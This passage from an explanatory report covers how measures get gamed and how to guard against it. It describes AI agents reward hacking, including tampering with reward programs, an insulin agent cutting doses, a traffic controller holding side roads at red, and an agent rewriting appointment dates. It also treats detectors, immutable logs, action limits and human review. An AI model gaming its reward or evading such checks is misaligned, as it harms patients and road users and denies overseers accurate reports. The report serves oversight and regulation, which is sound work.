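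One of Shihab and colleagues' six detectors looks directly for tampering. It uses checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and monitors the agent's requests to the operating system. It flags rewards that don't match the expected calculation and unauthorised attempts to access the reward program.

Checksums can't detect data that were already false when they reached the computer. The officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the pipes of the air-quality detectors and didn't touch the software. An agent that controlled a building's ventilation could produce the same effect by blowing clean air at the sensor. Separation therefore has to include the sensor's surroundings, which is difficult when the agent's job is to change them. Separation also doesn't fix a bad measure. A cleaning robot with no access to its camera or reward program can still push a mug under the table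 instead of putting it away.

### When the simulator is wrong

Most of this training takes place in simulators, which is safer. Reward repair begins by training an agent on the flawed proxy and letting it act so that people can see what goes wrong. This first round could cause the harm that the method is meant to prevent if it took place on a real road or with a real patient.

People who compare simulated runs can correct the reward but not the simulator. The designers of a sepsis simulator might ask doctors to compare two treatments, one of them a "silver bullet" that cures everyone in the simulator. The doctors would prefer the run in which the simulated patient survives. Their choice would fit the true objective, but it would strengthen the agent's preference for a treatment that might be dangerous in reality.

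An occupancy penalty offers some protection here if the baseline imitates what doctors do. Silver bullets are rare in the records, so an agent that used them often would receive a large penalty. The penalty would not help if the simulator were wrong about a common treatment. For instance, if the simulator overestimated the benefit of a standard dose of fluid, an agent could rely on that dose more heavily without departing far from ordinary practice.

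Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to develop a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. For an insulin controller, that would mean comparing its recommendations with doctors' decisions before it gives a dose, and then measuring patients' health separately from the reward. A traffic controller would need a trial that counts every journey, including those of drivers still waiting when the trial ends.

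## Which rules and checks make a measure harder to game?

Regulators and managers can guard against gaming by replacing the measure, having someone else do the measuring, checking the records, or restricting what an AI system may do. Better training methods can't stop people from gaming a measure, and they offer little protection when the measure covers the wrong thing.

### Replacing the one-year survival rate

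The Medicare requirement that worried doctors at Newark Beth Israel no longer exists. ProPublica reported that, from November 2019, transplant programmes did not have to submit survival data to keep their Medicare approval. Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens* quotes the agency's reasons for the change: programmes might be avoiding certain patients, and many organs were going unused. CMS said it would keep monitoring outcomes in other ways.

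Survival still mattered, because the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, also reviewed programmes with poor one-year results. In July 2022 it split its one-year measure into one for the first 90 days after a transplant and one for the rest of the year, which covers only patients whose new organ was still working on day 90. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring* describes two further measures of what happens before surgery. Since July 2023 the network has compared how often programmes accept the organs they are offered, and since July 2024 it has also compared how many of their patients die while waiting.

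A programme that improves one of these figures by being too cautious may now make another one worse:

| What a programme might do | Survival after transplant | Offers accepted | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline imperfect organs | Better | Worse | Probably worse |
| Keep a dying patient alive until day 366 | Better | No effect | No effect |
| Never put very ill patients on the list | Better | Little effect | Better |

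The new measures discourage only the behaviour in the first row. Risk adjustment only partly removes the gain from avoiding very ill patients. Ross-Driscoll, Di and colleagues (2026) studied the removal of kidney patients from waiting lists and found that removals rose disproportionately among Black patients. They warn that outcome measures may have unintended consequences unless someone also monitors access to the list.

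Hospitals can also raise their acceptance rate without transplanting more organs. Suppose a hospital receives 200 offers and accepts 20, or 10%. If it sets a filter to block 100 offers it would never have accepted, its rate doubles to 20%. The Alliance, an organ donation group, advises hospitals on how to reduce the refusals that count against them. Using filters isn't necessarily gaming. OPTN's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* lists greater use of them among the measure's aims, since an organ reaches a willing hospital sooner if others don't have to refuse it first. Risk adjustment should also remove some of the gain from filtering, because the formula assigns the worst organs a low probability of acceptance.

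Malamon, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance*, argue that splitting the year will produce more false alarms. A programme's score is

(actual failures + 2) ÷ (expected failures + 2)

where the added twos keep small programmes from getting extreme scores by chance. Suppose a programme expects three failures in a year, two of them in the first 90 days, and has six. Its score for the year is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. If all six happen to fall in the first 90 days, its score for that period is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. In data from spring 2022, 52 programmes scored above 1.75 on the old measure. On the new ones, 70 did so for the first 90 days and 30 for the rest of the year.

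Malamon and colleagues also say that the two new scores are closely linked, which could help programmes to predict one from the other and change the timing of their failure reports. They note, among other evidence, that the first score correctly predicted in 94% of cases whether the second would be above 1.75. But so few programmes scored above 1.75 that two unrelated measures would agree just as often (0.958 × 0.982 + 0.042 × 0.018 = 0.941). Agreement no better than chance is hard to reconcile with the strong negative correlations they report.

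It is unclear whether any of these changes led hospitals to use more organs. American hospitals discarded 17.3% of the kidneys recovered for transplant between 2000 and 2015, according to research cited in *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*. In 2020, the first full year without the Medicare requirement, they discarded 21%, according to *Deceased Donor Kidneys Utilization and Discard Rates During COVID-19 Pandemic*. The pandemic had made hospitals more selective, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of ending the requirement. Later comparisons are also difficult because a new system for allocating kidneys began in March 2021. *Increasing Discards as an Unintended Consequence of Recent Changes* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) links that system to more discards.

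An earlier change in oversight is easier to interpret. Wey, Salkowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Changes in OPTN Oversight of Kidney Programs*, compared kidney offers before and after the network revised its review rules in March 2017. The odds that a hospital accepted a lower-risk kidney rose by 5%, which would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to about 20.8%. For higher-risk kidneys, which cautious programmes have most reason to refuse, the change was not statistically significant.

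The effect on survival is just as hard to isolate. *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System Two Year Monitoring Report* (Schnellinger, Gauntt and Noreen-Burns, 2024) compares graft failures with a trend predicted from transplants between January 2018 and December 2021. Almost half of that period fell in the pandemic, so even a clear break in the trend would be hard to attribute to the new measures.

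CMS has begun to reward kidney transplants directly. Under the original 2024 rules of its Increasing Organ Transplant Access model, selected hospitals could earn 60 points for the number of transplants, 20 for accepting organ offers and 20 for graft survival. CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) has since revised the model and excluded veterans' and military hospitals. Weights like these reduce the incentive to refuse difficult cases, but could encourage hospitals to transplant organs that will do patients little good.

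### Taking measurement away from the people being judged

Chinese cities reported their own air pollution until the central government automated the system, mostly in 2013 and 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares reports from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city switched, allowing for weather and season. Actual pollution should not jump on that day, so a jump in the reports points to earlier manipulation.

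Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after automation. The new average was about 100, so the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, and satellites detected no change in the air. The jump was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities for which the researchers could estimate it separately. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

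The switch removed several ways to choose which readings counted. Stations began sending readings to the central government in real time, and differences between neighbouring stations triggered an alert. A daily average now required at least 20 hours of data instead of 12, and an annual average required 324 days instead of 60. Under the old rule, a city could have left out its 300 dirtiest days and still published an annual figure.

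The project was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan, mostly for instruments to measure other pollutants. It also had a benefit beyond enforcement. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, which suggests that false figures had led people to protect themselves too little. But the government was publicising air pollution at the same time, so better data may explain only part of the increase.

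Officials could still tamper with the air around automated instruments, as they did with cotton yarn in Xi'an. In 2016 the government therefore handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving other contracts to whichever firm ran their stations. The probability that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. This increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After a city gave its monitoring firm a contract, the stations reported less pollution, but satellites detected no change. By a rough calculation, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's gains in the cities that signed such contracts.

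Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, raises two objections. A city may hire the firm that runs its national stations to run its local ones simply for convenience. The satellite data are also averages over squares 10 kilometres across, so if a city moved polluting activity a few kilometres from a station, the station would correctly record cleaner air while the satellite average stayed the same. Yang adds that even if Fisman and colleagues are right, the reform made manipulation more expensive, since cities now had to award contracts in exchange for it.

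Collusion happened in at least one city. In Linfen in 2018, people blocked the instruments' air inlets, sprayed water on sensors and aimed fans at them, which lowered readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including employees of the outside firm, and a court sentenced a former director to two years in prison.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, shows that how auditors are paid matters. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a sample of their readings re-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. China's ministry also paid its monitors centrally but let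 them do other business with the cities.

Officials can game a measure that covers too little even when the data are honest. China's water monitoring stations detect only pollution that enters the river upstream of them. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes how officials strictly regulated factories just upstream of the stations and neglected those just downstream.

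### Testing cars on the road

Volkswagen's software could detect a laboratory test because regulators always ran it the same way. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by putting portable instruments in the boots of diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Since September 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an on-road test of this kind as well as the laboratory test. The route, traffic and weather vary, so software that detects a motionless steering wheel does not help a car pass the road test.

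Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so regulators set a looser limit for road tests. The limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, but at first a new model could emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. Regulators later cut this to 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams. A road test also counts only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still design a car that pollutes more outside them. Roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under these rules than from earlier models, because the newer cars have better exhaust equipment and the road test gave manufacturers a reason to keep it switched on.

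### Audits and statistical tests

Auditors compare a sample of records with independent evidence, such as medical notes. This deters gaming only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. English hospitals paid about $300 for each patient who stayed past four hours, so recording a late patient as on time saved them that much. If auditors check 2% of records and recognise every false one, the penalty must exceed $300 ÷ 0.02 = $15,000 per false record. Checking 10% of records would lower this threshold to $3,000 but take five times as much work.

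Statistical tests can direct auditors to suspicious records, but when gaming is rare, most of their warnings may be false. Suppose a test catches 60% of cheating classes and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, which is close to what Jacob and Levitt found in their simulations for Chicago schools. Among 1,000 classes, it would produce these results:

| Classes that cheat | Cheating classes flagged | Honest classes flagged | Share of flagged classes that are honest |
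|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 77% |

Punishing teachers based on the test alone would be unfair. The Chicago authorities avoided this by retesting pupils under supervision.

Missing data can also reveal gaming. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American air monitors recorded less often on days with a pollution alert. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on alert days. People had suspected that it was switched off deliberately during a huge traffic jam in 2013. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors. To limit false alarms, they used methods designed for many tests and looked for suspicious clusters, which they found in 14 metropolitan areas. As a deterrent, they considered filling the gaps with estimates, for instance from satellite data, so that switching off a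 monitor would no longer remove a bad day from the record.

Tests for bunching miss manipulation away from the threshold. A city that reported every pollution reading a third too low would have a smooth distribution and pass. Researchers had found suspicious gaps around China's "blue sky day" limit, but could not tell from them whether cities also falsified other readings. The jump in reported pollution after monitoring was automated suggests that many did.

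### More measures, surprise checks and less predictable targets

Using several measures works best when gaming one makes another worse, as with punctuality and cancellations on the railways. Adding measures that a manager can improve by the same trick, such as survival at 30 days and survival at one year, helps much less.

Each extra measure also brings more false alarms and more work. If a service has five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Staff can try to game each of the five, and someone has to collect and check all the data. Even a simple requirement can create a lot of work. In the American system for reporting crashes of automated cars, which covers about 110 companies, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, or 19,208 hours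 in total.

Unannounced checks prevent an organisation from improving only while it is being measured. English emergency departments brought in extra staff for the weeks when the government measured waiting times. If the government had measured waits in one unannounced week a year, a hospital would have needed the extra staff all year to be sure of the same result. For this reason, Bevan and Hood suggested making it harder to predict how the government would assess performance.

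A less predictable target also weakens the incentive to rush patients out just before a limit. Suppose regulators picked the limit at random, between three and five hours, after the patients had left. Discharging a patient after 3 hours 55 minutes instead of 4 hours 5 minutes would then raise the chance of meeting the target by only 10 ÷ 120, or about 8 percentage points. Under a fixed four-hour limit, the same ten minutes decides whether the target is met. But staff can't organise their work around a limit they don't know, and many would consider it unfair to be penalised under one. The fixed limit also seems to have saved lives, and nobody knows whether a random one would have done so. There is much less evidence for such schemes than for automatic monitors.

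### Does human review catch an AI system's errors?

Designers of medical AI usually let a clinician override its recommendations. This works if the clinician notices that a recommendation is wrong, but experiments suggest that people often don't.

In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

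| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the planted errors. In another experiment that year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help.

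In these experiments, human reviewers caught some errors, but the errors tested were obvious mistakes in single cases. Reward hacking can be harder to see. For instance, someone would have to review the patient's blood sugar over several days to notice the effect of the insulin agent's many small dose cuts.

Clinicians also need to be free to disagree with a system, unlike the naviHealth staff who reportedly had to keep patients' stays close to a program's predictions. Hospitals can monitor this by recording how often staff override the system. A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is properly reviewing its output. An auditor can find out which by re-examining a sample of accepted recommendations.

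### Trials, limits and records

Before relying on a system, a hospital can run it in shadow mode, in which nobody sees or follows its recommendations at the time, and staff later compare them with what happened. Andrew Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2021 for a widely used program that predicts sepsis. At one American hospital system, the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it would have raised alerts for 18% of all patients admitted.

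Shadow trials work well for predictions but less well for treatments or traffic control. If a program recommends a dose that doctors didn't give, the effect of that dose remains unknown. In shadow mode, an engineer could spot the car that never merges from its long series of recommendations to stay on the slip road. But the trial would not show how other drivers respond, so a small supervised trial would have to follow.

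Limits on permitted actions protect patients and drivers even if nobody has foreseen the loophole. An insulin pump can have a maximum dose, and a traffic controller can have a maximum time for keeping a side road at red. Simple restrictions also greatly reduced cheating in Thaman's tests of general AI agents. But a fixed limit may prevent the right action in an emergency, and a system can still game its measure within the limits. For example, if no red light may last more than two minutes, the traffic controller can keep every side road at red for the full two minutes.

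A log that the system cannot edit makes tampering easier to detect. In the Phoenix clinics, such a log could have kept the date a veteran first asked for, every later change, and the name of whoever made each change. An agent that rewrote dates to meet the 14-day target would leave evidence. The log would not help if the agent entered a false date from the start, unless the veteran received a copy and could object.

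A hospital should also monitor outcomes that are not part of the reward. For admissions software trained to raise the survival rate, these would include deaths among patients it refused. Small hospitals would find this difficult. In the invented hospital that turned away its four sickest patients, deaths among all 100 patients rose from 10 to 12. Investigators would need about 3,800 patients before the change and 3,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size with a standard statistical test. Treating that many patients would take the hospital 76 years, so regulators would have to combine data from many hospitals that use the same software, though reviewing individual refusals would be quicker.

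### What the law requires in December 2026

Emissions law in the United States and the European Union bans one form of gaming. With narrow exceptions, manufacturers may not install a device that weakens a car's emissions controls outside the test. None of the main rules on medical AI, public-sector AI or driverless cars explicitly bans reward hacking, although several require safeguards that would make it harder.

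The EU's AI Act has the broadest requirements. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. These systems must also keep automatic logs, and their human overseers must be able to override them and be aware of the tendency to trust them too much. Developers must address foreseeable risks, which arguably include a known loophole in a reward.

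Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Deciding on welfare benefits, sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products already covered by safety law | Many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

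A system in the first row that is on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software used only to improve efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. The new definition probably still covers a traffic-light controller that could cause a collision, but perhaps not one that only keeps pedestrians waiting. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

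In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI systems that diagnose or treat patients. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They can also agree with the FDA in advance on how a system may change after approval and how they will test each change. Such an agreement would limit a system that continued to learn from patients. However, American law does not define software for billing, appointments and other hospital administration as a medical device, and AI agents seem most likely to game a measure in those tasks.

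The American rules for driverless cars focus on reporting crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current order, which covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a human's supervision. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and many less serious ones each month.

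Some details of NHTSA's order make gaming harder. A crash counts if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so handing control back to the driver at the last moment doesn't keep the crash out of the figures. NHTSA chose this period to allow for handovers and for confusion about who is in control. The order also defines a crash by physical contact, which leaves less to companies' judgment than California's old count of interventions did. A company's duty to report begins when it hears of an alleged crash, so it can't wait until it has confirmed the facts.

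NHTSA rejected suggestions to go further by requiring independent verification or tamper-evident records, partly because these would delay reports and add to companies' work. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints. It also declined to collect data on near misses or the distance each fleet drives, because it uses the reports to find defects, not to rank companies.

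In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objects that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed, and that the order does not address under-reporting. The public also sees only part of what companies submit, and Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records limit what people can learn about such deaths.

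Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is considering requirements for how driverless cars behave. NHTSA expects to develop tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", along with measures to predict and track safety, according to a notice from the Office of Management and Budget. Repeatable tests treat manufacturers equally, but a company can train its cars to pass a test it knows in advance. Volkswagen's engineers exploited the same kind of predictability. NHTSA could reduce the risk by varying the test scenarios without notice and checking whether cars that pass also crash less often on public roads. To compare crash rates, it would need mileage figures that it has so far declined to collect.
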